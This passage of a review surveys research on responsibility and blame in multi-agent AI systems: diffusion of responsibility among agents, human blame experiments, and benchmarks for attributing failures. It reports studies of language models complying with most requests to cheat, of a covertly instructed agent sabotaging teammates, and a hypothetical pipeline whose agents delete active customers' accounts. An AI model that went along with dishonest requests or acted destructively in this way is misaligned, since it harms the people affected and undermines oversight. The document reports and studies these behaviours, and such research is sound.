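*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides better evidence, from tests of newer models from three developers. Each agent serves a different person, so it may hold back for reasons that would not apply in a team with one goal. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and somebody needs to decide which jobs matter most. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With OpenAI's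 GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%.

These percentages imply that the average number of active Sonnet 5 agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6 as the team quadrupled in size, while the average for GPT-5.6-sol rose from 3.3 to 4. The smaller and larger teams worked on different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole change.

Here too, Claude teams of every size did better when Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead even outperformed a single agent serving everybody, except in the largest groups.

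In another setting, agents book urgent patients into a full clinic, and the facts about a patient sometimes arrive over several calls. When they did, the agent handling the case already had every relevant fact for 57% of the patients that Claude Opus 5's teams failed to book in time. Many of these agents booked a later day instead of moving somebody's routine appointment.

The researchers fixed this without a lead by telling every agent to give urgent patients a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. A precise rule for a foreseeable situation may therefore work for a whole team even if a general duty to keep the system safe does not. The shop's agents could have had a rule against deleting any account without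 checking the last login, but only if somebody had foreseen that mistake.

### Believing that others are watching

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested whether a model reasons less carefully when it believes others are involved. Each model worked alone, but in most runs the prompt said that one to five other models would audit its answer. The task was to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered through a computer log, and the prompt also contained a wrong identifier as a preliminary guess. If there was one auditor, the prompt gave no opinion from it. If there were two or more, the prompt said they had already agreed on the wrong identifier.

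Adding a single auditor changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. The larger drop came when the prompt announced a consensus. With software bug reports as the background, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 100% with no auditors, 97% with one, and 23% with two. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy hardly changed with any of the three background texts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell less than GPT-5.4's.

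This looks more like conformity than a bystander effect, and Shehata and Li conclude that presence alone is not the mechanism. A bystander effect should also get worse as the group grows, yet GPT-5.4's accuracy on the bug reports recovered to 37% with five auditors. The one exception came with chat conversations as the background, where a single auditor with no stated opinion cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong identifier only 7% of the time and mostly failed to give the right answer, which is closer to what a bystander does.

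The paper also proposes a law for how independent judgement declines under social pressure, *S* = *S*₀e^(−*HL*/*γ*). Here *S*₀ is the model's accuracy without auditors, *L* is the total pressure the auditors exert, *H* is the difficulty of the task and *γ* is the model's resistance to that pressure. Shehata and Li have not fitted these quantities to their data, so the law cannot yet predict how a particular team will behave.

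The result suggests that telling a reviewing agent in a pipeline that two others have approved a change is riskier than telling it only that they exist.

### The seizure experiment again

In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated Darley and Latané's experiment with 26 agents built on Meta's Llama-3-70B. The agents played students in a conversation during which one of them had a seizure. Response times mean little for software, so each agent instead chose six actions in order. The table shows the percentage of agents that took responsibility for helping.

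| Other bystanders | People in 1968 | Plain agents | Agents that imagine scenarios | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| One | 62% | 96% | 62% | 69% |
| Four | 31% | 100% | 38% | 31% |

Plain agents helped almost every time, no matter how many others were present. The bystander effect appeared clearly only after the researchers added a module that has agents imagine how events might unfold, as part of a framework meant to imitate human psychology. The framework may therefore be useful for simulating people, but this result gives no reason to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary coding agent.

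Even the close match with people may partly reflect memorization, because a language model's training data probably included descriptions of such a famous experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tested language models on other classic findings in psychology, reports that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. The paper does not yet include its planned bystander test.

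Dong and colleagues also gave one agent in each group authority to command the others. Group size then made no significant difference. In groups of six, two-thirds of the leaders ordered others to help instead of acting themselves, and the remaining third both gave orders and acted.

Unlike the coders in the sepsis study, the plain agents had no assigned jobs that might have kept them from helping. Together with Shehata and Li's finding about the silent auditor, this suggests that dividing up the work makes agents more careless than the mere presence of others does.

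Teams can also waste effort for reasons unrelated to responsibility. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after the finding that each person contributes less as a group grows. It estimates that when language-model agents debate a question, output per agent falls at least as fast as *N*^(−0.87), where *N* is the number of agents, so four agents achieve at most 1.2 times as much as one. The agents' answers are also much more alike than those of people in groups, so extra agents add little. The paper calls the resemblance to human groups a structural analogy and does not claim that the agents are loafing.

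### Vigilance and lasting responsibility

Agents that neglect problems outside their own tasks could be told to watch one another, but in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), naming a misbehaving agent did not reliably get the team working again. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini cooked soup together in a video game, and in most of the 720 games one of them had secret instructions to misbehave. For each kind of misbehaviour, teammates eventually named the culprit in at least 88% of games. The team was more likely to recover when the message naming the culprit also described what had gone wrong.

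The agents were slow to settle on whom to blame when the culprit did useful work that belonged to another agent. At first, the others adjusted their own roles and spread blame across the team. In half the games, the researchers told agents to identify whoever was causing a breakdown. This instruction helped against the most damaging culprit, but it reduced output by 37.5% in games where no agent was misbehaving.

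*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a narrower duty. An agent that delegates a task must monitor it, check the result against an agreed criterion and step in if something fails. This duty lasts until the task is complete or the arrangement ends. If the second agent delegates part of the work to a third, it takes on the same duty for that part and still owes the first agent a result. An agent cannot escape accountability by delegating everything, as it could under Sun's accountability weights.

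The researchers tested the mechanism with GPT-5.4 on office-style tasks, dividing the necessary tools among the agents so that they had to cooperate. The mechanism scored 82.8 out of 100 for responsibility, compared with 72.6 for the best alternative. When they removed the delegator's continuing duty, the responsibility score fell to 68.5 and the task score fell from 72.8 to 60.4. Removing the duty of the agent that accepts the work lowered the task score more, to 50.4.

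The responsibility score in these figures is the average of four measures: how often agents report a tool's error, how often they change course after one, how often the change works, and how much of the task they complete. Nguyen and colleagues report that teams with higher responsibility scores also do better at the tasks, but this is partly because task completion is a quarter of the score. None of the measures covers blame or harm to anyone outside the team, and the researchers say the mechanism does not replace human accountability.

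The shop's agents might have scored well. No tool returned an error on the night the accounts disappeared, so they had no failure to report. The planner would have had to check the coder's routine against the agreed criterion, but the planner had written that criterion itself, which was to delete accounts more than two years old.

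## How people and organisations assign blame

The shop's managers, its customers and perhaps a court will decide whom to blame once the shop discovers that it has deleted customers' accounts. A simulation of accountability therefore needs rules for how people make that decision, and most of the models described so far simply assume them. The rules could instead be based on records of who accused whom after a disaster, and on experiments in which people punish or blame one another.

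### Accusations after the Grenfell Tower fire

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. At the public inquiry, the companies that had refurbished the tower and the public bodies that managed or regulated it blamed one another. The inquiry's lawyers drew these accusations as a diagram, the "web of blame", for their closing submissions. *The Anatomy of Blame* (Devoto and Cipriotti, 2025) turned the diagram into a directed network, in which each arrow runs from an accuser to the organisation it accused.

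The network has 21 organisations and 83 accusations, about a fifth of the 420 possible. Accused organisations returned 48% of the accusations, which works out at 20 pairs blaming each other. Accusations also clustered, in that two organisations linked to the same third one had a 62% chance of being linked to each other.

Devoto and Cipriotti compared the network with four null models to find out whether this pattern reflected strategy. They generated 999 artificial networks from each model and measured how far these were from the real network on a set of features, including mutual accusations and clustering.

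| Null model | What it keeps fixed or assumes | Average distance from the real network |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | The number of organisations and of accusations | 0.820 |
| Preferential attachment | Organisations that others have already accused attract more accusations | 0.745 |
| Out-degree preserving | How many accusations each organisation made | 0.462 |
| Degree preserving | How many accusations each organisation made and received | 0.067 |

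The degree-preserving model, which only shuffles who accused whom, reproduced the high rates of mutual accusation and clustering. Devoto and Cipriotti read both as signs of deliberate counter-blame and coalition-building, but the model contains no strategy.

The likely reason is that the organisations that made many accusations also tended to receive many. When accusations are concentrated among a few organisations, many will be mutual by chance. If all 83 had been among just 12 organisations, they would fill 63% of the 132 possible pairings of accuser and accused, so about 63% would be mutual even if no organisation had retaliated. In a random graph with 21 organisations, the figure is only about 20%.

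Devoto and Cipriotti reply that the degree-preserving model fits so well partly because it is so restrictive. In a network this small, fixing how many accusations each organisation made and received leaves little room for anything else to vary. They think the out-degree model is more realistic, because an organisation controls how many accusations it makes but not how many it receives. That model produced too few mutual accusations and too little clustering.

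They are right that counter-blame may be what made the heavy accusers heavily accused, in which case the degree-preserving model includes the effect it is supposed to exclude. But that would make the test uninformative, not evidence of strategy. The out-degree model may also have failed for a reason other than strategy. It picks targets at random, whereas some of the organisations at Grenfell may have attracted more accusations because they had done more to cause the fire.

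A separate test found no sign that organisations protected others of their own type. Accusations between organisations of the same type, such as two contractors, made up 19% of the total, compared with 22% when the types were randomly shuffled.

All of the data come from one diagram. It shows who accused whom but not who was at fault, so an organisation with many arrows pointing at it may be guilty or just a convenient target. The diagram also has no dates, so it can't show which accusations were made in response to earlier ones. A modeller could check a simulated inquiry against the Grenfell figures, but reproducing the 48% of accusations that were mutual would be weak evidence for the simulation, because shuffling the network also produces that figure. Correctly predicting which organisations accused each other, or in what order, would be stronger evidence.

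### Punishing people who delegate

Experiments can show how much blame a decision-maker would have received for acting differently, which an inquiry cannot. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, choose an unfair split of 9 each for the first two players and 1 each for the others, or delegate the choice to the second player. One of the two disadvantaged players could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group. In another version, the first player could delegate the choice to a die roll with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split.

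| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The first player escaped 69% of the punishment by delegating to a person, but only 36% by delegating to the die. When the delegate was a person, nearly all of the escaped punishment moved to the second player, and the pair's total hardly changed (5.02 points without delegation and 5.27 with it). Nobody can take points from a die, and the pair's total fell by about a quarter when the first player delegated to it.

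A simulation of delegation most obviously needs these two figures, how much punishment the delegator escapes and how much of that reaches somebody else. Both amounts also affect how often people delegate. When nobody could punish, 17% of first players delegated, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating also earned the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a ten-round version, the punishers never learned to punish delegators more, while the share of first players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

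Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a formula for responsibility. An observer starts with an estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. Each player's responsibility is their share of the total increase in that probability, and a player who lowers it has none. Chance events don't count, because only people can be responsible. In the shop, suppose the chance of losing the accounts is 1% at the start, 40% after the planner's paraphrase and 80% after the coder writes the routine, and the reviewer's approval makes the loss certain. If the agents count as players, the planner has 39% of the responsibility, the coder 40% and the reviewer 20%. If they count as chance, like the die, the reviewer has all of it.

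Unlike the formal rules for dividing responsibility, this formula has been tested against what people do. It explained 42% of the variation in punishment, while the unfairness of the outcome explained 21% and the unkindness of each player's choice 29%. However, it assigned only 2% of the responsibility to a first player who delegated to a person, and that player received 25% of the pair's punishment. A modeller who used the formula unchanged would therefore underestimate how much delegators are punished.

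People may also punish somebody who had no real choice. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) repeated the experiment with a second player who could choose only between two unfair splits. Delegators still escaped some of the punishment, and the second player was punished more than when the first player chose directly. This did not happen when the second player could only start a random draw.

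The second player in Zurich earned 9 points from an unfair split, so the punishment was partly for greed. A coding agent earns nothing by deleting the wrong accounts, which limits how far the results of these games apply to AI agents.

### Blaming a machine instead

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from blame better than delegating to another person. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was another person for about half of them, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many errors as the people in the room. Participants also said how much they would raise or cut the pay of the person who decided for them, by up to 40 units (€4), depending on whether that person delegated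 and whether the answer was right.

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm received an average reward of 12.96 units, compared with 8.53 for those who had relied on their own work. When the agent was human, the averages were 8.26 for those who had delegated and 7.29 for those who had not. Only the first difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

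The results do not quite show that machines protect delegators better than people do, because the researchers report no direct test comparing the two kinds of delegation. Delegators to the algorithm received 4.7 units more than delegators to a person, but the standard error implied by the reported figures is about 3.8 units, so the difference could easily be chance. Participants did not seem to expect any protection either. Somewhat more of them delegated to the algorithm (56%) than to a person (46%), but this difference was not significant.

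Later studies also give little evidence that involving a machine rather than a person reduces blame. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), people held selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than a person's, but punished them equally. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether that party was human or machine. Blaming one party more also meant blaming the other less.

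A simulation's results depend heavily on whether people treat an AI agent more like the second player in Zurich or more like the die. Suppose a manager gains 2 points from a shortcut that is certain to cause harm, and would lose 4.27 points in punishment for taking it themselves. If delegating to an AI agent spares the manager 69% of that punishment, about 1.3 points remain, and the shortcut is still worth taking. If it spares the manager 36%, about 2.7 points remain, and a selfish manager would not take the shortcut. The experiments do not show which figure is closer to the truth for AI agents.

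### Cheating without spelling it out

Delegation can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. In the first of 13 experiments, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

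| How the participant gave instructions | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| No machine: reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Stated what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Picked examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The dial let people cheat without describing a lie. A simulation could therefore make the chance of a harmful request depend on how explicit the instructions have to be. An employee who must write "delete the accounts of active customers" may hesitate, but one who asks an agent to cut storage costs as much as possible may not think about which accounts will go. When Köbis and colleagues made delegation optional, about half of the participants delegated whichever method was available, so the simulation's designers should not assume that people seek out vague instructions as cover.

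The researchers also compared how people and language models responded to written requests to cheat. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% of them in the die task, and about 60% in a second task, where cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective remedy, and general reminders about honesty were less effective.

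Small differences in compliance compound along a chain. If three agents in a row must all comply for the cheating to go ahead, and each decides independently, 6% of requests get through at a compliance rate of 40%, 22% at a rate of 60%, and 86% at a rate of 95%. Copies of one model will probably not decide independently, and a modeller would have to measure the rates again for current models. The experiments measured only dishonesty, not whom others would blame for it.

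### When one AI directs another

The experiment closest to a chain of AI agents is the last of five studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). It split the AI into a language model that planned a theft and a tool that carried out the model's instructions. British and American participants read about a user whose AI system stole money by hacking into bank accounts. Depending on the version, the user had either asked only for money, leaving the AI to choose the method, or told it to hack the accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

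| The user's request | How the story described the AI | User | Planning model | Acting tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money | One system | 50 | 74 (whole system) | 74 (whole system) |
| Make money | Two parts | 28 | 70 | 79 |
| Hack the accounts | One system | 87 | 47 (whole system) | 47 (whole system) |
| Hack the accounts | Two parts | 93 | 48 | 50 |

When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool more than the model that directed it, much as the Zurich students punished the person who made the final choice. Splitting the AI in two also cut this user's blame by more than 40%, although the user had done the same thing in both cases. The split did not reduce blame for a user who had ordered the crime.

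If this result holds up, a company could reduce the blame on its staff just by describing one AI system as several. But the comparison is between two separate studies. Participants in the later one were about eight years older on average, and their version of the story explained in more detail how the AI planned and carried out the theft. Either difference could account for some of the drop. Carro and Lagnado also tested only one split, so their result doesn't show whether the user's blame would fall by another 40% with each extra agent in a longer chain.

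Their ratings also did not add up to a fixed total. With one AI system, the user and the AI received a total of 123 points of blame, and with two parts the total rose to 177. Another study added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored the results. Participants then blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. A simulation in which blame always adds up to 100%, as it does under the Shapley value, would not reproduce this pattern.

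*Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?*, published online by *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in April 2026, suggests that people sometimes look much further back than the last actor. Its four experiments, with 1,777 participants, examined harm at the end of a chain of human actions, where one person's behaviour spreads to others. Participants traced the cause back as far as the second degree of separation and blamed whoever had started the chain. They blamed that person more if the chain branched and the consequences were worse.

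This seems to conflict with the Zurich result, where the person who started the chain escaped most of the punishment. The difference may be that the first player in Zurich left open whether anything unfair would happen, whereas someone who starts a harmful trend has already done what others then copy. The shop's planner falls somewhere in between. Its paraphrase contained the error, so it did not leave the choice open, but it never deleted anything.

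The study could help a modeller decide how far back along the chain to assign blame. In the shop, the reviewer is one link back from the lost accounts and the coder is two. The planner is three links back if the model leaves out the testing agent, and it is unclear whether people would trace blame that far.

### The nearest person

People may blame only the person closest to an accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A moral crumple zone forms when people wrongly hold someone responsible who had little control over what an automated system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but Elish points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

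*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the crash of Air France flight 447, for which the pilots took most of the blame. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, which left only human error. The paper predicts that people will likewise blame a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot's advice if the nurse fails to catch a recommendation for a dangerous medicine. The shop's reviewer, who is checking a change that has passed every test, is in the same position.

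Famous accidents show that crumple zones exist, but not how common they are. Blame also does not always fall on the most junior person. In a study by Schein and colleagues, participants were much less likely to hold a junior employee responsible for a failed investment than for a successful one.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, measured whom people blame when they cannot blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for an accident among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person using it and the AI itself. In one of the four scenarios, which was much like the shop's, an AI system deleted a business's data. A participant who gave the AI 65% of the fault wrote that it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". Of all participants, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one of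 the two scenarios they judged.

The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked for a new division. Three participants had each originally assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One gave the AI's share to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

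In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share rose noticeably. Much of this was proportional scaling, which courts often use when one wrongdoer cannot pay. In 27% of responses, the victim or the user received more than scaling would explain. A simulation that assigns blame to AI agents needs a rule for where it goes when they cannot answer for it, and these figures suggest that sending it all to the company would be unrealistic. (The participants decided alone, however, and real jurors might talk one another out of blaming the victim.)

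People do not necessarily hold an AI or its developer more responsible when an overseer has less freedom to act. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated drone and chose how to handle ten critical situations. When a support system restricted the actions they could take, their ratings of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues also tested a way to predict who gets the most fault. They asked participants whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and could have done so. Among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, the method ranked those with both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it highest, and those with neither lowest. In 84% of pairs, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as the other, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares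 of fault. But when participants had given the same answers about both parties, the two shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs.

A modeller could therefore use duty and capacity to predict the order in which people will blame the parties, but not how much blame each will get. In the shop, the reviewer had both and would rank first, unless jurors decided that the reviewer could not have prevented the mistake without seeing the original request.

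## Finding the agent at fault from execution records

Failure attribution is the task of identifying, from the record of a failed run, which agent and which step caused the failure. Jurors need to know what a reviewer and a planner each did before they can compare them, and when a pipeline fails, that information has to come from its logs. Researchers need the same information to check a simulation's forecast, such as a prediction that harm will start at the hand-off from planner to coder, against where the harm did start.

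### The first benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task along with a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failures by teams of agents answering real-world questions, often by searching the web. In 126 cases, a program assembled the team for the question, and the logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have logs of up to 130 steps.

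Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure, the step where it made the mistake, and the reason. This took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed.

The researchers then asked language models to find the same agent and step. In the main experiments, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of team, with and without giving the model the right answer to the question.

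| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the step barely beat a random choice, and reading the whole log at once did worse than random. Steps are harder to identify than agents partly because there are more of them. An agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). Models also lose track of details in long logs. In logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the labelled steps. But many of the misses were close. On the Magentic-One logs, reading the whole log at once found the exact step about 4% of the time and came within five steps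 43% of the time.

The methods did better at finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified which member of the Magentic-One team made decisive errors most often. A simulation that predicts which role will fail most often may therefore be easier to check than one that predicts what will go wrong in a particular run.

### Two definitions, two culprits

In Who&When, an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Formal theories of responsibility use the same counterfactual test. If several errors qualify, Who&When selects the earliest.

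*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition. It places the failure at the earliest step after which no feasible continuation of the run would have succeeded. In its example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to catch such errors misses it. The paper attributes the failure to the verifier because the team could still have recovered until then.

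A short log of the shop's failure shows how much this choice matters. In this example, nobody looks at the change again after the reviewer approves it.

| Step | Who acts | What happens | Could the accounts still be saved afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Tells the coder to delete accounts more than two years old | Yes |
| 2 | Coder | Writes a routine that uses the date each customer joined | Yes |
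| 3 | Testing agent | Confirms that the routine deletes older accounts and spares newer ones | Yes |
| 4 | Reviewer | Approves the change | No |
| 5 | Shop's software | Runs the routine that night | No |

If the planner had passed on the request accurately, the coder would presumably have used the date of the last login. The planner's error at step 1 is therefore the earliest one whose correction would have changed the result. But the reviewer could still have refused the change at step 4, so failure became inevitable only when the reviewer approved it. The two definitions place the fault at opposite ends of the pipeline, even though the facts are undisputed.

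Now suppose the shop has no reviewer and releases every change that passes its tests. Failure becomes inevitable at step 3, so the testing agent is at fault under Chen and colleagues' formal definition. But they also say that blame shifts to a later party if that party was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake. Nobody had asked the testing agent to compare the coder's description with the employee's request, so by this principle an earlier party is at fault. An annotator would have to decide which part of the definition to follow.

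Taken literally, the Who&When definition always selects the first mistake in the log. It involves correcting one mistake and then adjusting all the later actions "to ensure correctness". If all the later actions are correct, correcting the first mistake always leads to success, even if a later agent repaired that mistake in the original run. The annotators presumably used more judgement, since their task was to choose the most serious errors.

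The definitions also pick out different steps in real runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, separately marks the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovers, and the first visible sign of trouble. In its example, these fall at steps 4, 7 and 14. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by coding agents and found that the point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive error. In a quarter of the runs, the gap was 30 steps or more. Each of these runs involved a single agent, but in a pipeline, six steps could span several hand-offs.

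### How often experts agree

Even people who use the same definition often choose different steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps each. It defines the root cause as the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. If an agent faithfully carries out a faulty instruction, the fault lies with the instruction, so the planner would be at fault in the shop. When two of the 22 annotators, all graduate students in computer science, labelled the same failure, they named the same role 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of the pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart.

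*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disagreement is often legitimate, because a failure can have more than one valid cause. One analyst may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently judged every step of 289 logs and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked the remaining 56%.

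Those figures do not prove that every marked step was a valid cause. Some experts may have been stricter than others, or wrong, and the researchers did not test whether correcting a marked step would have made the run succeed. The argument is clearly right in the shop example, though, because the planner and the reviewer could each have saved the accounts.

In and colleagues asked models to rank the steps, and scored each ranking by how well it matched the number of experts who had marked each step, with 1 as a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from Magentic-One, against 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on logs from automatically assembled teams, against 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that models did badly on Who&When because it accepts only one answer. That may be part of the explanation, but their models were also newer than GPT-4o, and a ranking can earn partial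 credit, which exact-match scoring doesn't give.

The next table compares the benchmarks. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. (Chen and colleagues calculated it from the first round of labelling, in which they say they divided the logs evenly among three annotators, so it is unclear how many logs more than one person had labelled.)

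| Benchmark | Failures | Agreement between people | Best score for agent | Best score for step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | 184 | Unsure of 15–30% of labels | 53.5% in the original study | 14.2% in the original study |
| MP-Bench (In and colleagues) | 289 | All three marked 16% of the marked steps | Not scored | Ranking only |
| TraceElephant (Chen and colleagues) | 220 | Alpha of 0.72 for agent, 0.64 for step | 66.7% | 33.3% |
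| LongRCA Bench (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) | 1,140 | 66% for role, 40% for step | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Two trained people chose the same step in 40% of cases, which makes the 24.1% for LongRCA Bench look less poor. The 51.1% is only 10.8 percentage points higher than the 40.3% that would come from always naming the role most often at fault in each of the benchmark's five sources.

### Fuller records

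The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. A log of the shop's outputs would include the reviewer's approval but wouldn't show whether the reviewer had seen the employee's request.

The TraceElephant benchmark records every input to each step, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results, and describes how the team of agents was set up. A GPT-4o-based agent that could search the full record identified the step at fault 30% of the time and the agent at fault 66% of the time. Without the inputs and the team description, those figures were 17% and 54%. Letting the method rerun part of the task to test possible causes raised the score for steps to 33%.

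Early mistakes remained hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, models found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. An early planning mistake, like the garbled request at the shop, may have no visible effect until much later.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts at the end of a run and works backwards. It finds the step where the failure became visible and traces which earlier outputs fed into it. A language model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, who passed it on and whether anyone corrected it. The method also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges whether fixing each one would have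 prevented the failure.

In the shop, the method would trace the deletion back through the approval, the test result and the routine to the planner's message. It should then classify the planner as the source of the error and the others as carriers.

On Who&When, EMFA found the exact step in 33% of the Magentic-One failures and 50% of the others, without seeing the right answers to the questions. In the original Who&When study, the best figures without those answers were 9% and 17%. Both studies used GPT-4o, so the improvement came from better methods, not a better model. But EMFA's lead over its closest rival is small, only two failures out of 58 on the Magentic-One logs. EMFA also did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because the researchers developed it with GPT-4o.

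### Testing a diagnosis by replay

A method that matches an expert's label may only be repeating the expert's mistake. One alternative is to plant the error, so that the right answer is known. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, does this by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting a mistake, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026). This has the same weakness as Alqithami's test with planted saboteurs, because inserted mistakes may be unlike those agents make on their own.

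The other option is to correct the suspected step and see whether the run then succeeds. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this with 62 failures by agents in the back office of a simulated online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. A model reads the log of a failed run, chooses a step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the shop to its state just before that step, substitute the new action and let the original agent carry on. They do this five times, and also replay the agent's original action five times, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without a correction. The model's score is the difference between the two success rates.

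Replaying failed runs without repairing anything can be an important control. In one of the settings that *MASIF* (2026) tested, 42% of failed runs succeeded when replayed this way.

The best of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, although its lead over the others was not statistically significant. There were five failures that no model could repair. Canale and Soulis also checked how often each model picked the step that most other models had picked. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority most often but ranked only eighth at repairing failures, so a model's agreement with others about where a run went wrong does not reliably show whether it can repair the failure. They cite work by Naagarajan and Streif showing that always naming the last step is correct at least 67% of the time on some earlier benchmarks. When Canale and Soulis forced one of the better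 models to choose the last step, its score fell from 45 points to 28.

Each of these runs had only one agent, so the experiment did not test how to identify which of several agents was at fault. Replay would not identify the agent at fault in the shop either, since correcting either the planner or the reviewer would rescue the run. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an action can repair a failure that began elsewhere.

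### Tracing an action back to a person

Knowing which step went wrong does not show who the agent was acting for. *Auditable Agents* proposes two measures of how well a log preserves that information. Both use the responsibility chain, which runs from whatever carried out an action back to the person who set the task. For the deletion, the chain might run from the database tool through the coder and the planner to the employee.

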